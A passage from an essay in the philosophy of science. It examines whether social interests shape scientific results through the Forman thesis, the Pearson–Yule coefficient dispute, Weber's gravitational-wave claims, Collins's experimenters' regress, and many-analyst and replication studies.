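Comparison with other countries is a better test. Forman found that British physicists cared less about abandoning causality, and that Americans were mostly indifferent. In the Soviet Union, causality was part of Marxist doctrine. Abram Joffe, who ran much of Soviet physics, told a political audience in the 1930s that quantum mechanics was statistical but still causal, that nobody could picture it, and that its particles had lost their individuality. Although physicists in all four countries used the same equations, German physicists had promoted the theory as acausal, intuitive and protective of individuality.

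Forman accepted much of this. In a later article he concluded that quantum mechanics itself had little to do with the philosophical lessons physicists drew from it. On this narrower version of his thesis, Weimar culture shaped what physicists said the theory meant. The evidence allowed more than one interpretation. In 1952 David Bohm published a fully causal theory that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so no experiment of the 1920s could have shown that causality fails. Yet in 1927 Heisenberg announced that quantum mechanics had definitively refuted causality. His mathematics did not justify this confidence, and Forman's account of the Weimar climate helps to explain it.

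Culture may sometimes influence physics more deeply. Soviet theorists of the 1930s, working in a country that praised collectivism, described the behaviour of solids by treating the joint motion of many atoms as if it were a particle. Kojevnikov sees the influence of the collectivist ideal in this model. If he is right, that leaves open why physicists in capitalist countries adopted it. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011) admit in *The Forman Thesis* that the spread of knowledge across cultures is now the harder thing to explain. The simplest explanation in this case is that the model works even for people who have no interest in collectivism.

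### Pearson, Yule and a table of four numbers

MacKenzie chose a case that seems hard to explain sociologically because it concerns a formula. In 1900 Karl Pearson, Britain's leading statistician, and his former assistant George Udny Yule each published a way to measure how closely two yes-or-no attributes, such as vaccination and survival, are associated.

Simple comparisons of the same data give conflicting answers. *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (Yule, 1912) used records from smallpox outbreaks. In Sheffield, 95 per cent of vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a gap of 45 points. The gap was 36 points in two London hospitals and 11 in Leicester, where the disease was milder and the figures were 99 and 88 per cent. The same records can also be used to compare the percentage of survivors who had been vaccinated with the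 percentage of the dead who had been. That gap was 51 points in Sheffield, 49 in Leicester and 47 in London, so Leicester moved from last place to second.

Suppose a hospital treats half of its 200 patients with a new drug.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 | 10 |
| Untreated | 60 | 40 |

Yule's coefficient, Q, compares the products of the table's diagonals, which are 90 × 40 = 3,600 and 10 × 60 = 600. Q is their difference divided by their sum, 3,000 / 4,200, or 0.71. It equals zero when treatment makes no difference and one when, say, no treated patient dies. Yule admitted that he had no theory behind it and had "simply written down" a formula that met his requirements.

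Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient rests on the theory that each yes-or-no attribute is a crude reading of a hidden quantity that follows the bell-shaped normal curve, as height does. Recovery would mean that a patient's hidden resistance had passed some threshold. Half of these patients had the drug and three quarters recovered, which fixes the two thresholds. If the hidden quantities were unrelated, 37.5 per cent of all patients would be both treated and recovered, but the table has 45 per cent. A correlation of 0.574 between the hidden quantities would produce that 45 per cent, so Pearson's coefficient is about 0.57.

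Q has the clear advantage of not changing with the number of patients treated. If the hospital treats ten times as many patients, and 900 recover and 100 die, the drug works as well as before and Q remains 0.71, but the tetrachoric coefficient falls to about 0.51. Yule thought any sensible person would be puzzled by a measure that changed because doctors treated more people. He also mocked the hidden quantity, remarking that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead. Pearson and his colleague David Heron answered in 1913 with a furious paper of more than 150 pages.

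The choice between the two measures matters only when someone compares tables with different row and column totals, or compares a table with a correlation between measured quantities. When two tables have the same totals, Pearson's coefficient ranks them in the same order as any coefficient that meets Yule's conditions. The same is true of a third measure, phi, even though its value for the hospital table is only 0.35. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) reviews phi alongside Pearson's measure.

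MacKenzie's argument depends on Pearson's need for that last comparison. Pearson was a committed eugenicist who wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have more children than others. He could measure how closely brothers resembled each other in height, but for traits such as conscientiousness he had only teachers' judgements sorted into categories. The tetrachoric coefficient turned those categories into a number he could compare with the one for height. In 1903 he reported that both were about 0.5 and concluded that families pass on mental and moral traits as strongly as bodily ones. Q could not have supported that conclusion. Yule had no enthusiasm for eugenics and did not need the comparison. In his doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, MacKenzie proposed that "divergent social interests" had produced and sustained the quarrel.

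This is the best evidence in any of the three studies, because it ties a feature of the mathematics to something Pearson wanted to do with it. But purposes other than eugenics would also have led him there. He and Alice Lee used the same method in 1900 on the coat colour of racehorses, and anyone comparing the inheritance of colour with that of size faced the same problem, whatever they thought about human breeding. Later practice also suggests that Pearson and Yule each had a sound measure for his own kind of question. Psychologists still use tetrachoric correlations for right-or-wrong test answers, where a hidden ability is plausible. Medical researchers use the odds ratio, which is 6 for the hospital table and from which Q follows directly. Eugenics helps to explain why Pearson asked his question, and perhaps why he defended his answer so fiercely, but not why the answer suits the question.

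### Near and remote causes

MacKenzie explains Pearson's choice of coefficient in three steps. Pearson's place in the professional middle class inclined him towards eugenics, eugenics made him care about the inheritance of mental traits, and that research required a coefficient on the same scale as an ordinary correlation. The last step is close to the choice itself, and Pearson's papers document it. The earlier steps are weaker because many people with the same background did not take up eugenics. In *Statistics in Britain* (1981), MacKenzie claimed for Pearson only "a 'match' of beliefs and social interests".

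Even when a scientist's social views match his science, the views may not have come first. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards makes this point about the statistician and eugenicist R. A. Fisher in *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's book. MacKenzie conceded that eugenics did not explain what was new in Fisher's statistics, but he thought it had drawn Fisher into the field. Edwards replies that Fisher was already spending his school mathematics prizes on books by Darwin and other naturalists, so his eugenics probably grew out of his science. Historians who expect a social pattern can also easily misread a career to fit it. Edwards notes that MacKenzie presented William Bateson, Pearson's opponent, as a failure at Cambridge, although the university had made him a professor.

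Sometimes people with the same interest reach opposite conclusions. Hamish Spencer and Diane Paul, in *The failure of a scientific critique* (2000), describe how Heron and Pearson attacked the work of Charles Davenport and Henry Goddard, who believed mental defect followed Mendel's laws of heredity. All four men supported eugenics. Barry Barnes answered such cases by arguing that the connection between interests and ideas depends on the setting, so one interest can favour different ideas in different places. That may well be true, but a historian who relies on it has to say what in the setting made the difference, or the claim cannot be refuted.

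The choice of cases causes a further problem. Edwards compares the sociologist to someone who estimates the proportion of boys among schoolchildren by asking at a boys' school. Historians of social influence usually pick a dispute because they already suspect such influence, and disputes where they find none rarely become the subject of famous books. MacKenzie had already argued that exceptional people can be more instructive than average ones. That is reasonable for discovering how a social cause could work, but it doesn't show how often one does. Edwards thinks the bias can't be removed, since sociologists have backgrounds too. He is too pessimistic, because geneticists correct a similar bias. In the school example, they would ask the boys about their brothers and sisters and leave the boys themselves out of the count. A historian could similarly list every controversy in one journal over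 twenty years, study all of them, and report the results, including the controversies without a visible social cause.

A comparison case would need the same scientific problem but a different social interest. For Pearson, the comparison would be with researchers who had no eugenic aims but also had to compare categories with measurements. If most of them chose Pearson's coefficient, the problem explains the choice, but if they were content with Q, MacKenzie's case becomes much stronger. For Forman, the comparison needs physicists who knew the same experiments but lived outside the cultural climate of Weimar Germany.

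### Testing Forman's idea with data

Forman restated his thesis in *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity* (2022). The post-war mood, he wrote, made physicists hope "ardently" for a quantum mechanics without causality, look for one and accept it gladly when it came. Public lectures are decent evidence of what physicists hoped for but poor evidence of what they looked for in their research, which only notebooks, drafts and letters can show.

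Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans propose a large-scale test of Forman's thesis in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026). Computer models can place texts in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together. The researchers would train one model on the writings and images of a period, and another on those of a culture with the same technical knowledge but a different mood. If Forman is right, the discoveries of the next few years should lie closer to the first culture than to the second. They present this as a prediction that could fail, but report no result for Weimar Germany.

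As partial support, they cite *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), by Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn. The study uses citations to give each scientific paper two positions, one based on the work before it and one based on the work after it. When different people make the same discovery, their papers' positions based on later work are nearest neighbours. Of 80 papers the researchers examined by hand, 34 mentioned an independent rival, and another 30 belonged to sets in which the same scientists had spread one discovery over several papers.

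These results show that discoveries often come in pairs, as Robert Merton had argued decades earlier, but they don't show that culture is the reason. Scientists who read the same journals and face the same anomalies would also converge, and one of the study's own examples supports this explanation. In 1964 teams in Brussels, Edinburgh and London independently published the mechanism now named after Peter Higgs. They shared a problem in particle physics, and it is hard to name a local mood they also shared. The two versions of quantum mechanics are a similar case. Heisenberg wanted to do without pictures of the atom and Schrödinger wanted to restore them, yet in 1926 Schrödinger showed that their theories were mathematically equivalent.

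The Weimar test could separate these explanations if both models were trained on the same physics journals and differed only in the novels, newspapers and philosophy they learned from. The researchers would also have to remove the physicists' public lectures from the German material. Otherwise the model would learn about acausal physics from the same people whose ideas the culture is supposed to explain.

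## Can experiments settle disputes on their own?

Realists who accept all these case studies can still appeal to repetition. Mercury stood at about the same height in Florence as in England, whatever the politics of either place, and anyone who doubts a result can try the experiment again. Harry Collins thought this made repetition sound too simple. A second experiment checks the first only if it was done properly, and somebody has to judge whether it was. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described one case in which that judgement was easy and another in which physicists argued about it for years.

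### Copying a laser

The easy case was the TEA laser, which sends an electrical discharge across a tube of gas at atmospheric pressure. Collins followed the physicist Bob Harrison as he built two of them. Harrison had worked with such lasers before and knew experts in the field, but he still had great trouble getting his own to work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he eventually found and corrected errors in his apparatus, and the lasers then ran properly.

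Collins concluded that doing an experiment is a skill that people cannot fully write down or detect in themselves by introspection. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a handout on Collins's book, quotes his proposition that such knowledge "travels best (or only) through accomplished practitioners". Harrison could still tell when he had succeeded, because a working TEA laser can vaporise concrete, and anyone can see that without a theory of lasers.

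The philosopher Allan Franklin, a former experimental physicist and Collins's main critic, wonders what the laser is doing in the argument, since the copying plainly succeeded. Its role seems to be to show what is missing when the phenomenon is new. Collins's example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein predicted in 1916. In the early 1970s the reasoning went like this:

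1. Nobody knows whether waves strong enough to detect are reaching the Earth, so physicists have to build a detector and look.
2. If the detector records nothing, either there are no such waves or the detector is a poor one.
3. To find out which, physicists need to know whether the detector would respond to waves if there were any.
4. The obvious proof would be that it has already detected some, but whether there are any to detect is the question they started with.

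Collins argued that scientists can judge an instrument only by whether it gives the right result, but can learn the right result only from a good instrument. He called this circle the experimenters' regress. Shapin and Schaffer thought the people who copied Boyle's air-pump faced the same problem, because they could judge a new pump only by whether it produced the effects Boyle had reported. In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), the philosopher Nora Mills Boyd calls the regress the biggest threat to any account of how experiments justify beliefs. If the circle is real and only prestige or personality can break it, experiments don't have the authority that realists give them.

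### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first working gravitational-wave detector. He hung a large aluminium bar on a wire inside a vacuum tank, with layers of lead and rubber to block ground vibrations. A passing wave should make the bar ring very slightly, and crystals fixed to the bar would turn the ringing into an electrical signal.

Heat alone also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber used two bars far apart and looked for moments when both jumped together. Some of those coincidences would still happen by chance. To estimate how many, he compared the record from one bar with a delayed record from the other. A real wave cannot produce coincidences between signals recorded at different times, so any coincidences in the delayed comparison must be due to chance. If the undelayed records contain more coincidences than that, something is shaking both bars at once.

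In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting about seven peaks a day. Franklin (2010) reports in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that this was about 1,000 times the rate physicists had calculated from general relativity, and that a universe radiating so much energy would burn itself out quickly. Several groups took the claim seriously enough to build detectors of their own.

Six other experiments found nothing. The groups exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They also calibrated their detectors, which means testing an instrument with a known stand-in signal before trusting it on an unknown one. To do this, they put pulses of known energy into their bars and recovered them from the output.

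Weber's analysis failed that test. His program followed only the energy of the bar's vibration, while most of his critics used a "linear" method that also followed the timing of its swings. The linear method picked up the calibration pulses, but Weber's did not, whether he or his critics used it. The critics also tried his method on their own data, in case the linear one had missed the waves, and still found none.

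Weber admitted that a programming error had generated false coincidences between his detectors. Critics also suspected him of adjusting the threshold for counting a jump as a signal until the result looked best. The physicists Richard Garwin and James Levine showed in a computer simulation that this could create a signal from noise. Weber also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the two sets of data were four hours apart because one laboratory had used local summer time and the other Greenwich time.

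The four-hour mistake seems the most damaging because, by the reasoning behind Weber's own control, records four hours apart could contain only accidental coincidences, yet his analysis had found a signal in them. A critic could see this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist or what they look like, so the objection falls outside Collins's circle.

### Reasons and reputations

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins, who interviewed many of them between 1972 and 1975, thought the experiments alone could not have compelled them to. Weber had criticised all six negative experiments, and his opponents had criticised five of them. When Collins asked physicists whom they trusted and why, they mentioned the experimenters' honesty and intelligence, their record of past failures, the size and prestige of their universities, and their nationality.

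Collins thought a physicist he called "Q", who campaigned openly against Weber, played a large part in the dispute. One member of Q's group told him that an ordinary report of a negative result would have "just sunk without trace", so the group wrote a forceful one. Collins thought this paper tipped the balance against Weber because it "crystallized" the weight of negative results that other groups had already published.

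Feiten points out that physicists may use personal impressions of their colleagues even when scientific criteria are available, so the interviews do not prove that such criteria were missing. Some of these impressions are also evidence. Someone who has watched an experimenter make careless mistakes for ten years has a reason to doubt the next result, although nationality is harder to defend as a reason. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes this view and treats the dispute as both social and evidential. Experimental evidence alone may not have been enough to end the dispute, but physicists also had good grounds for trusting some colleagues more than others.

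Franklin thinks the physicists' ordinary reasons were enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002), he calls physics "a reasonable enterprise based on valid experimental evidence, criticism, and rational discussion". He holds that calibration breaks the circle, because it shows, without assuming anything about whether the waves exist, that a detector works. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), he describes Collins as a sceptic about experimental evidence. Collins complains on his website that Franklin has misread him, and says he never argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

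Collins replies that calibration depends on the "assumption of near identity of effect" between the stand-in signal and the real one. With a thermometer or a kitchen scale, the assumption is too obvious to notice. But several of Weber's critics calibrated their bars with electrostatic pulses, which push on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One physicist rejected the pulses for that reason and instead tried spinning a small bar nearby, so that its changing gravitational pull would shake the detector. Collins thinks Weber could have refused even that, since the pull of a nearby mass is not the same as a wave from space. In his view, Weber weakened his own case by agreeing to calibrate at all.

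Weber used a version of this defence. He conceded that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, but since only his own method had found the waves, he concluded that they must be longer than his critics supposed. He was in effect using the disagreement between the detectors to learn about the waves, as Collins's account predicts. If Weber had won the dispute, physicists would now say that the six other groups had discovered which kinds of waves don't reach the Earth.

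But later experiments tested this defence. The physicist Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber also suggested that energy stored in the metal might make his bars more sensitive than anyone had calculated, so that a weak wave could set off a large response. Drever's group tested this by feeding pulses too small to detect into their own bar for two months, and none became detectable. Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp, working in Germany, built a pair of detectors as similar to Weber's as they could and ran both methods of analysis on the data. They found no sign of anything affecting both detectors at once. Weber could have explained away each of these results too, but each time he would have needed a new assumption that nothing else supported.

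In 1976 Weber published a long answer to his critics, showing an excess of coincidences at every threshold he tried. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold, which chance produces fairly often, and more than four over a range of higher thresholds, which chance rarely produces. Nobody replied, and Franklin counted 14 citations of the paper, three of them by Weber himself, against 149 for Weber's 1970 paper. This lack of response is the best evidence for Collins's view that a community closes a controversy by ceasing to listen. Franklin reads it as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility as a gravitational-wave experimenter, and says that other physicists could perhaps have checked the claim only by reanalysing his data. They did not do so, and they had good reasons to expect it would be a waste of time.

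Collins and his opponent disagree less than their heated exchange suggests. The physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick, who knew both, thought they were saying very similar things. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (Kennefick, 2014) explains that an experimenter who accuses another of error can always be accused of error in return, and that the question is whether physicists can judge between the accusations on good grounds. Collins is right that no rule of logic forces physicists to stop trading accusations, and Duhem had already made a more general point of this kind about hypotheses. But Collins gives less reason to think that the physicists' grounds in 1975 were poor.

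### Calibration beyond the Weber case

Franklin concedes that the Weber case is unusual. He argues that in most physics experiments the stand-in clearly resembles the real signal, and that physicists work hard to establish the resemblance when it is unclear. This limits how far Collins can generalise from the Weber case. It also means the regress is most serious at the edge of knowledge, where experiments matter most.

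Boyd accepts that every calibration depends on earlier procedures, which depend on others in turn. Physicists stop the chain by adopting some assumptions provisionally and revising them if results go against them. The assumptions are therefore uncertain but still open to correction by the world. This is a more modest defence than Franklin's, and it seems right to me only to the extent that someone goes back to check the assumptions, which takes time, money and willing colleagues.

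The OPERA experiment in Italy shows how such a check can work. In 2011 its team announced that neutrinos, very light particles, had travelled from Geneva faster than light. Physicists searched the apparatus hard, largely because they didn't believe the result, a motive Collins would recognise. But they found a badly connected cable, which anyone could confirm without holding a view about neutrinos. Boyd contrasts this with DAMA/LIBRA, another experiment in Italy, whose team has reported a signal of dark matter for decades. No other experiment has corroborated it, and many physicists distrust the team's secretive habits.

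Franklin's defence works best when calibration and measurement are separate, but physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, calibrate the detectors while taking data. Perovic (2017) argues that the two procedures are so closely linked there that philosophers should stop insisting on their independence. Perovic does not think this revives the regress, which relies on too crude a picture of how calibration and measurement fit together.

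### What a null result is worth

A null result is the outcome of a search that finds nothing. Physicists can use Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how much a null result should lower their confidence in a signal. The calculation requires numerical inputs, and the ones here are invented.

Suppose a competent detector reports a signal 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. An incompetent detector reports a signal 10 per cent of the time in either case. A physicist starts with a probability of 0.5 that the signal is real and 0.5 that the detector is competent.

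If the signal is real, the chance of a null result is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. If there is no signal, the chance is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.925. A null result therefore lowers the probability that the signal is real from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.925), or about 0.35. The drop is small because the detector may not work.

Now suppose that calibration has raised the physicist's confidence in the detector to 0.95. The chance of a null result is then 0.14 if the signal exists and 0.9475 if it doesn't, so the same null result lowers the probability of the signal to 0.13. Repetition can also lower the probability without calibration. If six detectors each have an even chance of being competent, and their faults are independent, six null results lower it to 0.02.

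The regress appears when the physicist uses the null result to judge the detector. Suppose two people both start with a probability of 0.5 that the detector is competent, and both reason correctly from the null result. The one who was 99 per cent sure of the signal beforehand will lower that probability to 0.11, while the one who gave the signal a 1 per cent chance will leave it almost unchanged, at 0.51.

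| Starting probability of the signal | Probability that a detector is competent | Null results | Final probability of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | One | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Six, with independent faults | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Six, all competent or all not | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | Six, with independent faults | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | Six, with independent faults | 0.001 |
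| 0.99 | 0.95 | Six, all competent or all not | 0.78 |

Calibration has the effect Franklin claims. A believer who starts by giving the signal a probability of 0.99 still gives it 0.71 after six null results from untested detectors, but only 0.001 if the detectors have passed their tests. The last row represents Collins's reply, that all six calibrations may rely on one assumption about what a real wave does to a bar. If they do, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the believer can still give the signal a probability of 0.78.

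The theorem does not supply these inputs, so the community has to decide how plausible the signal was to begin with, how far to trust each detector, how often detectors miss signals or register false ones, and whether their faults are independent. It can have evidence for each of these judgments. The rate of signals Weber reported was a thousand times too high, which is a reason to start with a probability well below 0.5. Detectors with different designs are less likely to share a fault. Doubts about how bars respond to waves do not help Weber's case much, because he used bars too.

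### Waves without Weber

The first good evidence for gravitational waves came from radio astronomy. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning star that gives off regular radio pulses, in an eight-hour orbit around another star. Over the following years Taylor's group found that the orbit was shrinking at the rate Einstein's formula gives for a system losing energy through gravitational waves.

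Kennefick's account of how theorists received this result is a good test of both sides. Some of them had long doubted that the formula applied to orbiting stars. Two of these sceptics asked Taylor for his data, which he sent them on tape, but they never published a challenge. Kennefick thinks they lacked the standing to get time on a radio telescope and had also failed to find a weakness. In his view, they ran out of "sociological space" before they ran out of logically possible objections. When a small discrepancy did appear in the 1980s, Taylor and Thibault Damour attributed it to the different paths of the Sun and the pulsar around the galaxy.

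Gravitational waves were not detected directly until 14 September 2015. LIGO is a pair of American observatories, in Washington State and Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and measures tiny differences in their length. The two sites recorded the same brief signal about seven thousandths of a second apart, and physicists identified its source as the collision of two black holes. The event is the first in the catalogue that the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) introduce in *GWTC-5.0*.

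LIGO's physicists also faced Collins's question about stand-ins. They calibrate the detectors by pushing on the mirrors with laser light, and *Calibration Uncertainty's Impact on Gravitational-Wave Observations* (2022) also discusses calibrators that use rotating masses, much like the spinning bar of the 1970s. Their analysis raises another circularity, because they infer a signal's source by comparing the signal with models based on general relativity. According to Yetman (2023), in *Annotated bibliography*, the philosopher Jamee Elder argues that LIGO therefore detected the collision of black holes only indirectly, and explains how astronomers reduce the problem. One safeguard is to search several detectors for matching disturbances while assuming little about their shape. A search of this kind was the first to pick out the 2015 signal.

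In August 2017 gravitational-wave detectors recorded the collision of two neutron stars. Satellites detected a burst of gamma rays about two seconds later, and telescopes then found the glow of an explosion in the part of the sky that the detectors had indicated. These observations helped show that the detectors worked, roughly as the hole in the concrete had for the laser, because people who knew nothing about LIGO's mirrors could see that something had happened at the place and time it indicated.

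By January 2025 the three collaborations had counted 390 candidates that at least one search rated more likely than not to be real, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue. The loudest is about 77 times the level of the noise, and nobody seriously disputes it. The collaborations also used one loud signal to check the calibration of a detector that had drifted out of adjustment. In 1972 that would have been a pure case of the regress, but it is reasonable now because physicists have a lot of other evidence about what the waves are like.

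Faint signals still require judgement. Each candidate's probability depends partly on how common the collaborations assume such collisions to be. This assumption is the starting probability in the Bayesian example. Search programs can also disagree sharply. One gave a candidate from 20 April 2024 a probability of 0.02, and another gave it 0.98. The collaborations later withdrew nine of the 114 alerts they sent out as significant during the latest period. Williams (2026), in *Lurkers at the Threshold*, re-examined 42 borderline candidates from the previous catalogue. Of these, 29 passed his checks, seven looked like noise or instrument faults, and six gave results he could not interpret reliably.

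None of this means that Weber detected gravitational waves. He was right that they exist and that a detector on Earth could find them, and most of the physicists who rejected his results already believed they exist. But the 2015 signal stretched space by about one part in 10²¹, roughly a hundred thousand times too little for his bars to detect. Pulses strong enough to register in them several times a day would have been obvious in LIGO's data, and none have appeared. A defender could say that the source went quiet after the 1970s, and no experiment can now prove otherwise. The consensus of 1975 may have owed something to Q's campaign, but far better instruments have since found nothing to overturn it.

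## How large are the social influences that have been measured?

Reputations affected physicists' decisions in the dispute over Weber's bars, but a single dispute can't show how often that happens or how much difference it makes. For about the past fifteen years, researchers have tried to measure both by giving many teams the same data, repeating published experiments, or sending reviewers the same manuscript under different authors' names.

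Such studies can detect noise in judgement, where competent people draw different conclusions from the same evidence without leaning in any particular direction. They can also detect bias, where people who want a certain answer reach it more often than people who don't. Social causes can also affect which questions scientists ask, whatever the answers turn out to be. Sociologists who explain beliefs by interests need evidence of bias, because noise shows only that the evidence left room for judgement, and few realists would deny that money and fashion influence which questions scientists ask.

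### Many teams, one set of data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the referees those players had met in their careers. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

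The answers ran from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. The teams chose which other facts about the players to adjust for, and used 21 different combinations. For example, 20 teams adjusted for a player's position, since defenders may foul more than strikers, but nine did not.

The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The highest estimate had a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66, so it tells us little, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

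Silberzahn and colleagues also checked whether the team leaders' beliefs had biased their results. Before seeing the data, the leaders rated how likely they thought the effect was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.14 with their later results. The correlation was 0.43 for the ratings they gave when they submitted their final analyses, which suggests that the leaders changed their minds to fit their results and not the other way round. But with so few teams, the margin of error on the first correlation was −0.25 to 0.49, so the study could have missed a moderate bias.

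Results were more mixed when Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used an international opinion survey and immigration figures for 31 countries, and had to submit a plan before running their analysis. Seventy-one teams produced estimates, from 1,253 statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams also gave 89 written conclusions, with some teams giving a separate one for each of two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

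The organisers identified 107 decisions that several teams had made in reaching their estimates. These decisions explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, attitudes to immigration and prior belief in the hypothesis explained at most 1.2 per cent, and about 95 per cent remained unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They could measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow, and choose among six policies. Immigration might well weaken support for unemployment benefit without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had reproduced the usual situation of a social scientist, who has a hypothesis and some data that seem to suit it. Some of the spread is probably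 a real difference between questions, but a reader of any one published paper would still not know how much its result depended on the author's choices.

These results measure underdetermination, and they give a sociologist part of what the strong programme requires. The teams' results varied widely on the same evidence, so something besides the evidence influenced them, as in Bloor's image of a boat pulled by two ropes. But Breznau and colleagues could not find what that influence was, and neither the teams' training nor their opinions explained much of the variation.

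### Did the teams find what they wanted?

The figure of 1.2 per cent may leave out some bias. A researcher who favours immigration could choose the model that gives the more welcome answer. Comparing only researchers who chose the same model would miss this bias, because their opinions affected the results through the choice of model. Breznau later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas to avoid this problem. Before any analysis, the organisers had asked the participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. From the answers, Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

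The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, on a scale where zero means that immigration has no effect on support for social policies. That gap of 0.033 is small, but it grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, size, skill and experience. The adjusted gap is about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Combinations of five design choices accounted for 68 per cent of it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the highest. Other participants, who marked the designs without seeing the results, gave both groups lower marks than the moderate teams.

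In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers in Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis but found that the result depended on how teams were sorted by discipline. Some categories contained only one team. A model that adjusts separately for each category fits such a team perfectly whatever it found, so the team has no influence on the estimate of bias. This effectively excluded four teams and 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect of opinion was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant in only three, all close to the original.

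In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied that they had made a coding error and stood by their conclusions. In another version of the reply, they suggested that their critics were biased too, because the critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. Bloor's reflexivity tenet invites this argument, but publishing practices offer a more ordinary explanation. As Silberzahn and colleagues had pointed out, editors rarely publish a reanalysis that agrees with the original, so the published ones nearly always disagree.

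The result depends on how four teams were sorted, which matters more than whether that sorting was an error or a choice. With only nine teams on one side, the study could hardly have been robust. The safest figure is the unadjusted gap of 0.033, which is about a quarter of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles and could easily be due to chance.

Randomised experiments give better evidence of bias, because the researcher controls the one thing that differs. Borjas and Breznau describe two. In the older one, by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript on the well-being of students who had occupied a campus building. Half read that the activists were doing better than other students and half that they were doing worse, and the manuscripts were otherwise identical. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were doing well.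 Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to judge an invented study of majority and minority groups, and those who read a left-liberal conclusion thought the research design better. Political sympathy changed these judgements, but the topics were politically charged and the reviewers had no data to check.

### Repeating published studies

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a network of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Nearly all the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from about 0.40 to 0.20.

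The largest project of this kind so far is SCORE, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and carried out by 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Tyner and 291 co-authors, reports its replication results. They repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, usually with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. For about half the papers, the repeat found a significant effect with the same pattern. For one in ten, it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats.

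SCORE also tested papers without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes the tests, which differ in how much the second researcher changes.

| Test | Data | Analysis | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | 143 | 74% of papers gave roughly the same numbers, 54% exactly the same |
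| Robustness | Same | Chosen afresh by at least five analysts per paper | 100 | 74% of analyses led to the same conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear one, 2% to the opposite |
| Replication | New | Same question | 164 | 49% of papers held up |

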